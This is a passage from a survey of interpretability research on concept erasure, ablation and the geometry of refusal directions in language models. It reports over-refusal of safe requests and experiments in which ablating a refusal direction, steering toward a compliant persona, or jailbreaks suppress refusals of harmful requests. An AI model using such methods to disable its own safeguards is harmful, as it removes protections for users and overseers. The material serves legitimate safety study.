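Phrase boundaries were easy to decode, but removing them didn't lower BERT's word-prediction accuracy. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT had already used this information in earlier layers. For part of speech, INLP lowered accuracy far more than random removal did, and restoring the labels reversed the drop, so BERT probably does use something closely tied to part of speech. The evidence for dependency labels is much weaker. Removing 738 of the 768 dimensions of BERT's activations at random already cut accuracy to 12.3%. When the researchers hid the words that BERT had to predict, accuracy was 4.67% after either INLP or random removal.

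Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) argue in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a drop in accuracy after INLP doesn't show that the model used the concept. They prove that a maximum-margin probe can put weight on correlated features even when the concept's own features classify every example correctly. This happens when the correlated features also separate the classes among the examples nearest the boundary.

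Suppose the first coordinate of an activation encodes profession and the second encodes gender, and a classifier predicts profession from the sign of the first coordinate alone. A gender probe that has also picked up some profession information points along (0.6, 0.8). Ablating that direction turns the activation (0.5, 1) into (−0.16, 0.12), so the classifier now predicts the wrong profession. Under amnesic probing, this error would count as evidence that the classifier used gender, although it never did.

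### LEACE

LEACE removes a concept in one step and with less disturbance. It makes the class averages equal and, among all affine maps that do so, changes the activations least in mean square. He and colleagues note that for a concept with two values it removes at most one direction in whitened coordinates. In that case the general formula in *LEACE* simplifies to

r(h) = h − [w·(h − μ) / (w·m)] m

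where μ is the average activation, m is the mean difference and w is the discriminant. LEACE therefore uses both of the vectors that researchers call the direction of a concept. The probe weights determine how much to subtract, and the mean difference determines the direction of the subtraction.

In the two-dimensional example, with the data centred on zero, LEACE replaces the first coordinate with 0.9 times the second. This removes the concept but keeps the background the two coordinates share. If the classes are equally common, the mean squared change is 0.44, compared with 1.25 for ablating the mean difference. A later layer that uses the first coordinate for its background still receives most of that background.

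The conclusion can depend on the removal method. When Belrose and colleagues repeated the part-of-speech experiment on BERT one layer at a time, INLP, which removed 360 dimensions, did the most harm at layer 6. LEACE, which removed 17, had little effect before layer 8 and did the most harm at layer 11.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) reports that removing random directions did more harm than INLP did in two of three cases, which is a further problem with INLP. This didn't happen with LEACE or with mean projection, which ablates the mean difference and comes from *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022). LEACE and mean projection gave very similar results.

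Belrose and colleagues also removed part of speech from every layer in turn, fitting each eraser to activations that the earlier erasers had changed. In LLaMA-7B, the prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random subspaces left it at 0.69. In Pythia-6.9B, it rose from 0.64 to 3.57. A predictor that uses only token frequencies would score 2.66 on the same text. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information should not do worse than that, so some of the increase in Pythia must come from general damage, even though erasing random subspaces raised its loss only to 0.66.

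Linear erasure can also leave the concept available to later layers. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, note that a nonlinear probe can often recover a concept after LEACE, and a transformer's later layers are nonlinear. They add that if the rest of the content depends statistically on the concept, no method can erase the concept completely and preserve everything else. For example, nurses use more medical vocabulary than other users, so we can't remove every trace of the profession and keep the vocabulary intact.

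### A truth probe split into SAE features

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined which parts of a truth direction affect a model's answers. They instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer deceptively when judging whether factual statements were true or false. The direction separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98 at the last prompt token in layer 20. They found it by regressing the activations on the labels, so it is closer to a mean difference than to trained probe weights. They rejected a logistic probe because its most important features depended too much on regularisation. The top 30 features of an unregularised probe and a strongly regularised one had a Jaccard overlap of only 0.07.

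They then ranked the 16,384 features of a sparse autoencoder twice, once by the alignment of each feature's decoder vector with the probe direction and once by the gradient of the model's log-odds of "True" against "False" with respect to the feature's activity. The top 100 features in each ranking had 12 in common, about twenty times as many as expected by chance. But the other 88 features most aligned with the probe were not among the 100 to which the output was most sensitive.

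Ablating features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of the answers with 16 features and 27% with 54. Ablating features that ranked high only on the probe's list flipped 6%, and ablating random features flipped 1%. These figures probably overstate the difference between the shared and probe-only features. With features ranked on one half of the statements and ablated on the other, the shared features flipped 12.2% of the answers and the probe-only features 8.5%.

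A comparison of several sets of 16 features shows where the problem lies.

| Ablated | Answers flipped |
|---|---|
| The full probe direction | 18.1% |
| Features that contribute most to the probe's score | 17.6% |
| Features high on both rankings | 12.1% |
| Features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| Features with the largest gradients | 5.4% |
| Random features | 0.8% |

The probe direction as a whole passes the necessity test. The features most aligned with it have a weak effect, probably because ranking by alignment ignores how active a feature is. The ranking in the second row accounts for activity and finds features with almost as much effect as the full direction, using only the probe and the activations. Features chosen by gradient alone have no more effect than those chosen by alignment. So the experiment is better evidence against ranking features by alignment than against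 the probe direction.

Removing more features can also have less effect. Removing 96 shared features flipped 31% of answers, the highest share, but removing all 126 flipped only 10%, because the lower-ranked features pushed the answer the other way.

Tiwari and colleagues interpreted a result only if the model still answered "True" or "False", which it always did. This coherence check rules out gibberish, but a model that answered "False" to everything would also pass. This is a concern here because, among 800 statements, 86 answers flipped from "True" to "False" and only 4 flipped the other way.

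The method also requires the SAE to capture the probe's signal. For a probe that detects cheating in code written by another model, Qwen3-8B, the SAE's reconstruction preserved only 26% of the gap between the probe's scores. Ablating the probe-aligned features flipped about a third of the probe's predictions on the reconstruction but almost none on the real activations.

### Medical errors that steering did not correct

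Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, tried to use a decodable signal to correct a model's mistakes. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered each medical exam question ten times. Liu called a wrong answer "overthinking" if at least six of the ten attempts were right, since the model could evidently solve the question. A linear probe distinguished these errors from other errors with 71.6% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.67. That accuracy is not much better than the 66.7% from always guessing the larger class. A separate probe distinguished overthinking errors from correct answers with 81.5% accuracy.

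Liu tested 29 steering configurations with fixed directions, and none reliably improved accuracy on 1,273 test questions. One method predicted the type of error (overthinking, wrong facts or faulty logic) from the activation, then steered towards correct answers along the direction for that type. It changed accuracy by −0.2 points, with a 95% interval from −2.8 to +2.4. Steering along the component shared by all types of error lowered accuracy by 12.1 points. The three conditions that Liu examined in detail changed 38 to 56% of the answers, so the steering wasn't simply too weak.

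Ablating the mean difference in activations between correct answers and overthinking errors lowered accuracy by 3.6 points (p = 0.01), while ablating each of ten random directions raised it by 0.3 points on average. The random results had a standard deviation of 1.8 points, so the 3.6-point loss is only about two standard deviations from their average. A variant that first rescaled the activations lowered accuracy by 2.1 points, which could be chance. Liu's abstract calls the mean-difference ablation LEACE, but LEACE itself remains untested on this problem.

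If the loss of accuracy is real, it has at least two possible explanations. The direction may overlap with others that the model needs to answer medical questions, or it may itself be part of correct reasoning. Liu considers the two equally consistent with the data. Either way, the ablation doesn't show that this direction causes the model's errors, since removing the cause should have raised accuracy.

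The probe read the last token of the finished answer, so it may detect a consequence of the error rather than its cause. A probe at the end of the prompt, before the model had begun to reason, was right only 54.4% of the time, against 50% by chance. An error can leave a clear trace in the final activation even if changing that trace would not have prevented the error.

### Redundancy and repair

The model can also compensate for an ablation. When Elazar and colleagues removed coarse part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. Later layers may have rebuilt the information from other token positions or from nonlinear traces that the removal left behind. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that ablating one attention layer can cause another to compensate, and *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) attributes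 part of such compensation to neurons in the last layer.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of this compensation comes from neurons responding to their inputs in the same way as before the ablation, not from a response to damage. Suppose one neuron raises the log-odds of the right answer by 5, and a later neuron responds to it by lowering them by 2, for a net effect of 3. If we remove the first neuron's signal, the second neuron's opposing effect also disappears, so the log-odds fall by 3 instead of 5. This smaller drop can look like repair even though the rule relating the second neuron's output to its input hasn't changed.

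The researchers tested this account on true-or-false questions in four models. In each model, one or two neurons carried 53 to 57% of the total effect on the answer. Of 81 later directions that these neurons could influence, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the strength of the neurons' signal, and 52 of those 68 opposed it. The researchers picked the directions because they write words for truth or falsity, so the proportion that oppose the signal may differ elsewhere in the model.

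The same work raises a problem with ablating a direction to zero. Suppose the component along a direction averages 3 on true statements and 1 on false ones, so the neutral value is 2. Setting the component to zero removes the difference between the classes, but it also moves every activation past the usual value for false statements, so part of the effect is steering towards "False". This could explain why nearly all the flips that Tiwari and colleagues saw went from "True" to "False". Setting the component to its average over both classes avoids most of this problem. LEACE does something similar by subtracting deviations from the average activation.

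### Ablation as a test of sharing

Ablating one concept's direction can change behavior that depends on another concept, even when the two don't share a direction. Suppose profession and harmfulness lie on perpendicular axes, and a later layer makes the model refuse when harmfulness minus profession exceeds 0.5. A nurse's question about the sedative has a value of 1 on both axes, so the difference is 0 and the model answers. Ablating profession raises the difference to 1, and the model refuses, although the harmfulness value hasn't changed.

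A null result doesn't rule out sharing either. If two mean differences have a cosine of 0.31, ablating one leaves 95% of the length of the other. A retrained harmfulness probe would probably work about as well as before, and refusals might not change. The cosine is a more sensitive measure of overlap than either test.

### Necessity checks and their controls

An informal forum proposal would routinely require ablation tests for probes that monitor safety. A direction would have to detect a behaviour on held-out data, steer it more strongly as the steering strength increases, and reduce it when ablated. If the confidence interval for the reduction includes zero, the check raises an alarm. The proposal is based on one person's tests of two behaviours in four model families and hasn't been peer reviewed. Its rule for choosing between two versions of the mean difference also uses a threshold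 fitted to those same tests. Some directions in the tests detected and steered a behaviour, but ablating them didn't reduce it.

Such a check seems worthwhile, but its results need interpretation. An alarm may mean that the direction mostly tracks a correlated attribute, or that the model has other routes to the same behaviour. A pass may reflect general damage. Three controls help to tell these apart:

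- **Random removal.** The control should remove the same number of random directions, and ideally also as much of the activation, because a single random direction contains so little of it that removing one is usually harmless.
- **Coherence.** Valid output isn't enough. The model should also keep its accuracy on unrelated tasks and its next-word probabilities on neutral text.
- **Retraining the probe.** A new probe should fail on the ablated activations, and researchers should test it on examples that they didn't use to find the direction. They should also train probes on later layers, where the concept may reappear.

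Liu's results show why held-out examples matter for the last control. When Liu removed three directions and tested on the same data used to find them, a classifier's accuracy at distinguishing three types of error fell from 51.4% to 25.8%, below the chance level of 33.3%. Accuracy fell by only 0.2 points when Liu found the directions on one half of the data and tested on the other.

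## Do the safety features of a model share one direction?

Refusal is the best-known behaviour for which a single direction seems to pass both the steering and ablation tests. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues tested the refusal direction, the mean difference between harmful and harmless requests. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) summarises their finding that removing this direction can reduce refusals of harmful instructions, and amplifying it can make a model refuse harmless prompts. Arditi and colleagues concluded that a single direction mediates refusal.

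Later experiments support the basic finding. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) removed a refusal direction from Llama-3.1-8B, and the refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 68% to 20%. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) tested eight models that refused requests more often when certain text was added at the end. Pushing against each model's refusal direction undid 41 to 92% of that rise, and pushing along it raised refusal of the original requests by 4 to 39 percentage points. Random directions of the same length changed refusal by at most 2 points. They still had less effect than the refusal direction when scaled up to disturb harmless text as much as it did.

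A direction can make a model refuse more or less often even if different kinds of refusal depend on different directions, or if many other directions would also work.

### Refusing from ignorance and refusing for safety

Models also refuse questions because they don't know the answer. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, asked whether these refusals share a direction with safety refusals. They wrote 213 sets of four prompts, each set sharing a topic and format. For example, all four prompts might ask for a phone number. One asks about a fictional person, whose number the model can't know, and another asks about a real person, whose number is private. The other two are controls, which replace these people with targets that the model can safely give information about. Son and colleagues kept only the sets on which all six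 of their models refused or answered each prompt as intended.

The direction for each kind of refusal is the mean difference in activations between the refused prompts and their own controls, at the last token of the prompt. The highest cosine between the two directions across layers was between 0.70 and 0.79 in every model. The two directions share neither refused prompts nor controls, so a shared baseline can't explain their similarity.

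High cosines are more likely to arise by chance at this position. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found that activations just before the reply have an effective dimension of only 9 to 15 in four models. In three of them, the 95th percentile of chance cosines was between 0.41 and 0.51. Son and colleagues' cosines are well above this range, although choosing the best layer inflates them somewhat.

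Shared templates are another possible explanation. Son and colleagues tried to rule them out by comparing raw activations. In Llama, the average cosine was 0.898 between the two kinds of refused prompt and 0.938 between the two kinds of control, and the controls were more alike at every layer of all six models. Son and colleagues take this as evidence against the template explanation, but shared templates would produce the same result, because the controls share them too. Subtracting matched controls is a better safeguard because it removes whatever a prompt has in common with its control. It doesn't remove side effects of the edits, such as both kinds of refused prompt naming more unusual targets than their controls.

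Son and colleagues also split each direction, scaled to length one, into a part along the bisector of the two and a part perpendicular to it. The common part had a length of 0.92 to 0.95 and the specific part a length of 0.32 to 0.39. These figures contain no new information, because they follow from the cosine c:

common part = √((1 + c)/2), specific part = √((1 − c)/2)

If two unit vectors have a cosine of 0.70, each has a component of length 0.92 along their average direction and one of length 0.39 perpendicular to it. For a cosine of 0.79, the lengths are 0.95 and 0.32. Even two perpendicular unit vectors would have a "common part" of 0.71 along their average direction.

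Probe transfer was stronger in one direction than the other, a difference that the cosine can't show. Probes trained on safety refusals and their controls classified refusals from ignorance with 80 to 86% accuracy, but probes trained on refusals from ignorance reached only 58 to 63% on safety refusals. Son and colleagues infer that the safety direction contains more of the shared signal. Part of the gap may simply be because refusals from ignorance were easier to detect, with 95 to 96% accuracy for their own probes against 82 to 86% for safety refusals. Accuracy also depends on the probe's threshold, which may suit one set of prompts better than the other.

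Adding either direction generally made the models refuse more of the control prompts, strongly in one version of Llama and weakly in Gemma. In a tuned Llama model, the logit lens showed that the part the two directions share favours words such as "sorry" and "regret". In one example, adding the part specific to each kind of refusal changed the reason the model gave, from missing information to safety or the reverse. So the two kinds of refusal probably share a component closely tied to producing a refusal, though the model may still represent missing information and danger along different directions.

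### Fifty-five kinds of harm

A common direction for harmfulness itself would be a separate finding. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained 55 linear probes on the attention outputs of Llama-3.1-8B, one for each kind of harmful request, from employment scams to racial hatred. In all layers but one, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the total squared length of the probes' weight vectors. If those vectors have equal lengths, the average cosine between them is about 0.95.

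However, all 55 probes used the same ten safe prompts, which came from a different dataset from the harmful ones, so each probe could do well just by telling the two datasets apart. Even if the averages of the 55 categories lay in unrelated directions from the centre of the harmful prompts, their differences from the safe average would have cosines of about 0.95 if the safe average were a little over four times as far from that centre. Probe weights are not the same as mean differences, so this calculation is only a guide, but a gap that large between two datasets is plausible. The probes also generalised poorly, averaging 90% accuracy on held-out examples but 65% on prompts from other datasets.

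Shah and colleagues then ablated each probe's direction and trained a new probe, which also did well. They take this to suggest that each kind of harm has a more complex representation. This is weak evidence, because ablating a probe's direction can leave most of the mean difference in place.

The interventions don't settle whether the model uses the common direction. Ablating it, or the whole subspace of 55 probe directions, raised the number of safe responses to 100 harmful prompts from 89 to 91. Steering along the common direction had a much larger effect, cutting the success rate of one automated attack from 94% to 50%.

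### Eleven kinds of refusal

Joad and colleagues compared the directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of incomplete requests and of requests that treat the model as a person. In Gemma-2-9B, most pairs of directions had a cosine between 0.4 and 0.6, and several pairs were close to perpendicular. Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions are geometrically distinct.

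Ten of the 11 directions used the same pool of harmless prompts, so we would expect cosines of around 0.5 even between unrelated kinds of refusal. But each average came from only 32 prompts, and noise lowers cosines, so the typical values are hard to interpret. The nearly perpendicular pairs are better evidence of difference, because the shared pool should have made them more similar. The directions also fell into two clusters, one for safety and content policy and one for requests that the model couldn't fulfil or understand.

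Steering along any of these directions changed refusal rates in much the same way. At the reported strength, all 11 made Gemma refuse more than 90% of both harmful and harmless prompts. Those rates are too close to 100% to show differences, but the two rates also rose together at lower strengths. Other models showed some exceptions, such as Qwen, which refused only about half of each group when steered along the direction for incomplete requests. The directions differed more in the style of refusal. The one for requests that treat the model as a person led to replies about not being human, while the one for incomplete requests led to short expressions of confusion.

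Ablation showed larger differences. After Joad and colleagues removed the safety direction, the models rarely refused unsafe requests, but they still refused about 30 to 50% of incomplete, unanswerable or unsupported ones. Removing a component common to all 11 kinds of refusal lowered refusal more broadly. Both results make sense if the decision to refuse depends on several signals, any one of which is enough to cause a refusal.

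Joad and colleagues found a similar pattern with sparse autoencoders. All the kinds of refusal shared a small core of features, and a longer list of features was specific to one or a few kinds. They ranked each feature by how much more often it was active on refused requests than on harmless requests that the model answered. The ten rankings again shared a baseline, so a feature that is rarely active on those harmless requests has an advantage in all ten.

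### Different directions with the same effect

According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Wollschläger and colleagues found in 2025 that refusal is governed by cones, infinite families of directions that can all mediate it.

We might expect this, because a small push changes the log-odds of refusal by an amount roughly proportional to g·v, the dot product of the gradient and the steering direction. Every direction less than 90 degrees from g raises the log-odds, and so does any sum of such directions with positive weights. Even two perpendicular directions can both raise them. If g lies halfway between the two, each has a cosine of 0.71 with g and produces about 71% of the largest effect possible for a push of that length.

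In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) studied Qwen3-1.7B, which often gives confident wrong answers to questions about recent events. When the model does refuse, it nearly always begins with words such as "As of my knowledge cutoff". Kazei derived one direction from a linear probe that distinguishes upcoming refusals from wrong answers, and another from the SAE feature most closely associated with this opening.

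A probe trained on all the refusals and wrong answers was 81 degrees from the SAE feature. For steering, Kazei used a probe trained only on questions about events after the model's knowledge cutoff, which was about 75 degrees from the feature (cosine 0.25). Kazei tested the directions of this probe and the SAE feature on 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly. Steering strongly enough along either direction made nearly all of the replies begin like a refusal. Adding random vectors of the same length did not do this, as long as they were no longer than the activation itself.

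Kazei added these vectors after the model's last layer, where only the final normalisation and the output vectors remain. There, any direction that raises the score of "As" far enough above the other words produces the same opening, whatever else it contains. The SAE feature needed a push about half as large as the probe direction did. A third direction, which Kazei optimised to produce the opening, was closer to the feature (cosine 0.64) and needed the smallest push of the three.

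Only about 30% of the forced openings led to complete refusals. In the rest, the model wrote something like "As of 2024" and then gave an answer. Kazei got about the same proportion by writing the opening words into the reply without changing any activations. So the two directions have the same effect on the first word, but neither necessarily represents the model's lack of knowledge.

### Separable categories can share a component

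Two kinds of refusal can share a direction even when a classifier can tell them apart, so the classifier's accuracy doesn't show that they have separate mechanisms. Suppose the average activation is (0, 0) on neutral prompts, (2, 1) on harmful requests and (2, −1) on questions about the model's own instructions. The second coordinate separates the two refused categories, with neutral prompts in the middle. But both categories differ from neutral prompts by 2 along the first coordinate, and their mean differences from neutral have a cosine of 0.6. A classifier trained to separate the two categories doesn't use this common component, because it cancels when we subtract one average from the other.

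In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) studied these two categories in Gemma-2-9B. They trained one linear classifier to separate harmful requests from neutral prompts, and another to separate questions such as "What is your system prompt?" from the same neutral prompts. The two weight vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.25. To check whether the shared neutral class had affected this result, they trained a third classifier on the two refused categories. Its cross-validated accuracy was 100%, and the neutral prompts scored near the middle.

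They conclude that the shared class can't explain the geometry. But the invented example has the same pattern, and its two categories share a large component. A shared baseline would normally raise a cosine anyway, so it's a poor explanation for a low one. Noise is a better explanation, because they fitted each direction to ten prompts per class in a space of 3,584 dimensions.

Khindkar and Povarova's interventions are more informative. When they ablated SAE features associated with harmful requests, the refusal rate for those requests fell from 100% to 55%, but the rate for questions about the model's instructions stayed at 100%. When they ablated features associated with questions about the instructions, the refusal rate for those questions fell to 35%, while the rate for harmful requests was still 95%. Much of the drop to 35% was a change of style. According to another language model,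 which they used as a judge, many formal refusals had turned into evasive replies and few into real answers.

The effects were also less selective later in the model, where ablating the features for harmful requests affected both categories. Khindkar and Povarova favour an explanation with two distinct circuits, but the results would also fit a model that recognises the two categories separately and then uses shared machinery to write refusals.

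Over-refusal, the mistaken refusal of a safe request, raises the same problem. For instance, a model may decline to translate a sentence because it mentions violence. In Llama-3.1-8B, Maskey and colleagues found a cosine of 0.41 between the directions for over-refusal and for refusal of harmful requests. They computed both directions by subtracting the average for the same benign prompts, so we might expect a cosine this high even from two unrelated classes.

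A probe could also separate the two kinds of refusal almost perfectly from the first layer, though Maskey and colleagues acknowledge that this may reflect wording and the source of the prompts. Neither result shows whether the refusals share a component. Ablation suggests that they partly do, because removing the general refusal direction reduced both kinds, although it reduced refusals of harmful requests more.

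### Recognising a problem and refusing

A model can represent a request as harmful and still comply. According to *Minionese*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) separated harmfulness from refusal by taking a harmfulness direction from the user's instruction and a refusal direction from a token after it. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared these two directions across the layers of Llama-3.1-8B. The cosine similarity between the directions was highest a little over a third of the way through the model and fell to near zero in the late layers.

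The geometry alone doesn't justify calling the two directions "harmfulness" and "refusal". Chua and colleagues derived both from the same 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, changing only the token position, and on such prompts harmfulness and refusal nearly always go together. The best evidence that the two are distinct comes from jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. In the late layers, one kind of successful jailbreak left activations high on the harmfulness direction and low on the refusal direction, while another did the opposite. The second pattern is a problem for the single-direction account because the model complied despite high activations along the refusal direction.

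Training can also change the angle between the two directions. Chua and colleagues fine-tuned the model so that harmful requests would activate both directions together. The cosine between the directions rose in the trained layers, and the average success rate of attacks fell by a factor of 4.7. The training also included examples of explicit refusals, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to the smaller angle.

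To study a related question about moral judgement, Reblitz-Richardson derived one direction from activations before refusals and compliant replies, and another from activations before approving and disapproving judgements.

| Model | Effective dimension before the reply | Cosine between refusal and judgement | 95th percentile of chance cosines |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 14.7 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
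| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.6 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.2 | 0.08 | 0.51 |

The low cosines in OLMo and Llama are compatible with two unrelated directions, so they don't establish the active separation that Reblitz-Richardson infers from them. If chance cosines exceed 0.41 only 5% of the time, about a third of unrelated pairs would have cosines within 0.10 of zero. A moderate overlap would also be hard to detect in so few dimensions.

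In a second, more direct experiment, Reblitz-Richardson exchanged parts of the activations between 42 pairs of matched requests in OLMo and measured how the responses changed. Exchanging more of the subspace that represents moral content changed moral judgements more, but the effect on refusal levelled off at about what a single harm direction produced. So refusal in OLMo seems to depend on harm more than on other moral content. In Llama, refusal responded to moral content more broadly.

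The refusal direction seems to come largely from later training. Before instruction tuning, the difference between OLMo's representations of harmful and harmless requests had a cosine of only 0.155 with the final refusal direction. Noise doesn't explain this low value, because directions estimated from separate halves of the data agreed almost perfectly. The cosine is still about twice the 95th percentile of chance cosines for this comparison, so the earlier model had a weak precursor of the refusal direction.

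Models also need to recognize questions that have no answer. The cotangent of −540 degrees is undefined, for example, but models may answer "0". Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, tested 11 models on impossible questions about mathematics and code. A single direction separated these from answerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.94. Its average cosine with the direction for safety refusals was just 0.087.

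Du and Hu obtained that figure after removing the 100 directions along which answerable questions vary most. Without this step, the average cosine was 0.24 and the highest was 0.78. They attribute most of the extra overlap to topic, format and syntax. This may be right, but the removed directions could also contain something that recognising impossibility and refusing have in common.

The refusal direction also detected impossible mathematics questions fairly well, with an average AUROC of 0.83 and a range from 0.60 to 0.96. Even so, the models rarely responded to these questions with an ordinary refusal, and Du and Hu found essentially none in the 50 cases they checked for each combination of model and subject. Steering along the recognition direction changed how often the models acknowledged that a question had no valid answer, in the clearest cases by 33 to 52 percentage points more than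 steering along random directions.

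## Do identity features share directions with safety features?

In this research, "identity" can mean the persona a model adopts, the language of a prompt, or the demographic group a person belongs to. A model may represent these quite differently, so evidence about one may not apply to the others. Researchers have compared directions or features for personas and languages with those for safety. The best evidence on demographic groups comes from opinion surveys and doesn't involve refusals.

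### A compliant persona and refusal

*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (Zhong and Li, 2026) compares the refusal direction with a direction for a compliant persona in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The persona direction is the average activation under instructions to answer every question fully minus the average under instructions to be evasive. Its cosine with the refusal direction was −0.18 in Llama (an angle of 100 degrees) and −0.28 in Qwen (106 degrees).

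Zhong and Li call the persona and refusal directions approximately orthogonal. Their cosine similarity is −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen, which would be more than 11 and almost 17 standard deviations from zero if the directions were random. But directions computed from activations overlap much more by chance than random directions do. Reblitz-Richardson's measurements on the same two models suggest that directions from two unrelated contrasts could easily overlap as much as persona and refusal do.

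A negative cosine is also to be expected because several of the evasive instructions tell the model to refuse. The persona direction is therefore partly a contrast between not refusing and refusing, so it would point somewhat away from the refusal direction even if the model had no separate representation of a compliant persona.

Steering towards the compliant persona greatly reduced refusals of harmful requests in both models. Zhong and Li argue that the persona can't have simply cancelled the refusal signal, because the persona and refusal directions are far from opposite. But whether steering cancels the signal depends on the size of the push as well as the angle between the directions. Suppose harmful requests lie one unit further along the refusal direction than harmless ones. A push of five units along a direction whose cosine with the refusal direction is −0.18 would lower the refusal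 component by 0.9 units, which is most of the gap.

Their better evidence comes from removing the persona component again after steering. Two layers after the push, removing it restored most of Llama's refusals and brought Qwen's slightly above their original rate. Removing a random direction at that layer changed almost nothing. Four layers after the push, removing the persona component restored only about half of Llama's refusals and few of Qwen's. A likely reason is that the layers in between had already responded to the persona component and written the results along other directions. (Zhong and Li also removed the component at the layer of the push itself, but this merely undoes the push.)

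They conclude that the model still computes a refusal signal, but that the persona prevents it from affecting the reply. Consistent with this, adding the refusal direction after the push brought back some refusals, but adding it at an earlier layer didn't. They acknowledge that the early addition may have caused a separate problem.

The controls leave some doubt about how specific the effect is. Removing a random direction is a weak control, and removing an equally large component along some other direction would be fairer. None of the eleven conditions steered along a random direction of the same length. Many of Llama's steered replies to harmful requests were incoherent or off-topic, so general disruption may explain part of the loss of refusals.

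### How later layers couple perpendicular directions

Suppose the persona direction p and the refusal direction r are exactly perpendicular. Adding a·p to an activation then leaves its component along r unchanged at that layer. But if the next layer responds by adding a·Bp, for some matrix B, the component along r changes by

a (r·p + r·Bp)

The first term is zero, but the second can have any value. If r·Bp is −0.5, pushing two units along the persona direction lowers the refusal component by one unit at the next layer.

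A layer can also combine the two components without changing either. In the earlier example, the model refuses when harmfulness minus profession exceeds a threshold, and a single neuron with input weights r − p could compute that difference. Its weights are 45 degrees from r and 135 degrees from p, so a compliant persona can cancel the neuron's response to a harmful request, although a probe along r would give the request the same score with or without the persona.

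Normalisation layers also couple directions, even if the model has learned nothing about personas. Suppose an activation has length 10 and a component of 2 along r. A push of length 10, perpendicular to both the activation and r, increases the activation's length to 14.1. When the next layer scales the activation back to a standard length, the component along r shrinks to 71% of its usual value. A random push of the same size would shrink it by about the same amount, so the missing control in Zhong and Li's experiment matters.

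Wollschläger and colleagues observed such coupling between two refusal directions in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025). One was the usual mean difference, and the other was a direction they constructed that is perpendicular to it but also affects refusal. They ran 128 harmful instructions through the model while ablating one of the two. Whichever one they ablated, activations in later layers also had a lower cosine with the other.

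They therefore proposed a stricter test than the angle between directions. Two directions are representationally independent if ablating either one leaves the activation's cosine with the other unchanged at every layer. They found pairs that came close to meeting this standard, but only after building it into their search. Applied to persona and refusal directions, the test could show whether the persona weakens the refusal component itself or only its effect on later layers.

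### A preference direction that personas share

Personas with opposed behaviour can still share a direction. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma-3-27B pairs of tasks and recorded which one it completed. From these choices they estimated a utility for each task, which is higher the more often the model picks that task. They then trained a linear probe to predict the utilities from the activation at the end of the task prompt, with the model in its default assistant role. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the measured utilities at 0.87.

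Next, they prompted the model to adopt six other personas and applied the assistant's probe without retraining it. If the probe detected only what the assistant would prefer, it should predict another persona's utilities no better than the assistant's own utilities do. The hardest case was a cruel persona, whose utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with the assistant's utilities but +0.24 with the probe's predictions. In all 42 combinations of one persona's probe and another persona's choices, the probe predicted the choices better than the first persona's utilities did.

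The probe's scores for harmful content also depended on the persona. In the default role, the probe gave lower scores to replies that fulfilled harmful requests than to replies that fulfilled benign ones. Under the cruel persona, the order reversed. A probe on a separate text-embedding model, trained to predict the same utilities, kept the original order, so the content of the conversation alone probably doesn't explain the reversal. However, the reversal occurred only in Gemma and only at the end of the reply. At the end of the request, and in a second model, Qwen-3.5-122B, the gap only narrowed.

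Steering is further evidence that the personas share something. Gilg and colleagues added the assistant's preference direction to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from those of the other. Averaged over the six personas, the probability that Gemma chose a given task rose from about 5% to 95% across the steering strengths they tested. The same direction also affected refusals, so preferences and safety behaviour aren't fully separate in this model.

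We would have concluded otherwise from the angles between the personas' own probes. For the assistant and the six other personas, the average cosine between probe weights was only 0.09, and the highest was 0.31. Gilg and colleagues point out that many weight vectors can detect the same thing. This seems right, but the ordinary variation from changing a probe's training data can't explain such low values. When they retrained the assistant's probe without one of the five task sources, its cosine with the original was between 0.71 and 0.96.

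A better explanation may be that persona prompts change how the activations scatter, which affects probe weights. Comparing the probes' patterns would be more informative.

The personas also share directions only partly. When the researchers trained a probe on one of the six personas and tested it on another, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.43 with the second persona's utilities and 0.67 with the first's. So the probe retained a strong bias towards the persona it was trained on.

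The result may also depend on the model and on how it acquires a persona. Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-3.5-122B to adopt a sadistic persona and found almost no transfer between that persona and the default assistant, with correlations of −0.10 and 0.05. Steering along the preference direction also did not control Qwen's choices the way it had controlled Gemma's. In a smaller Llama model, however, the assistant's probe transferred to fine-tuned personas.

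### Safety features and the language of the prompt

In Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, Upadhyaya and Sikdar compared the five SAE features that best predicted harmful responses with the five most specific to the prompt's language.

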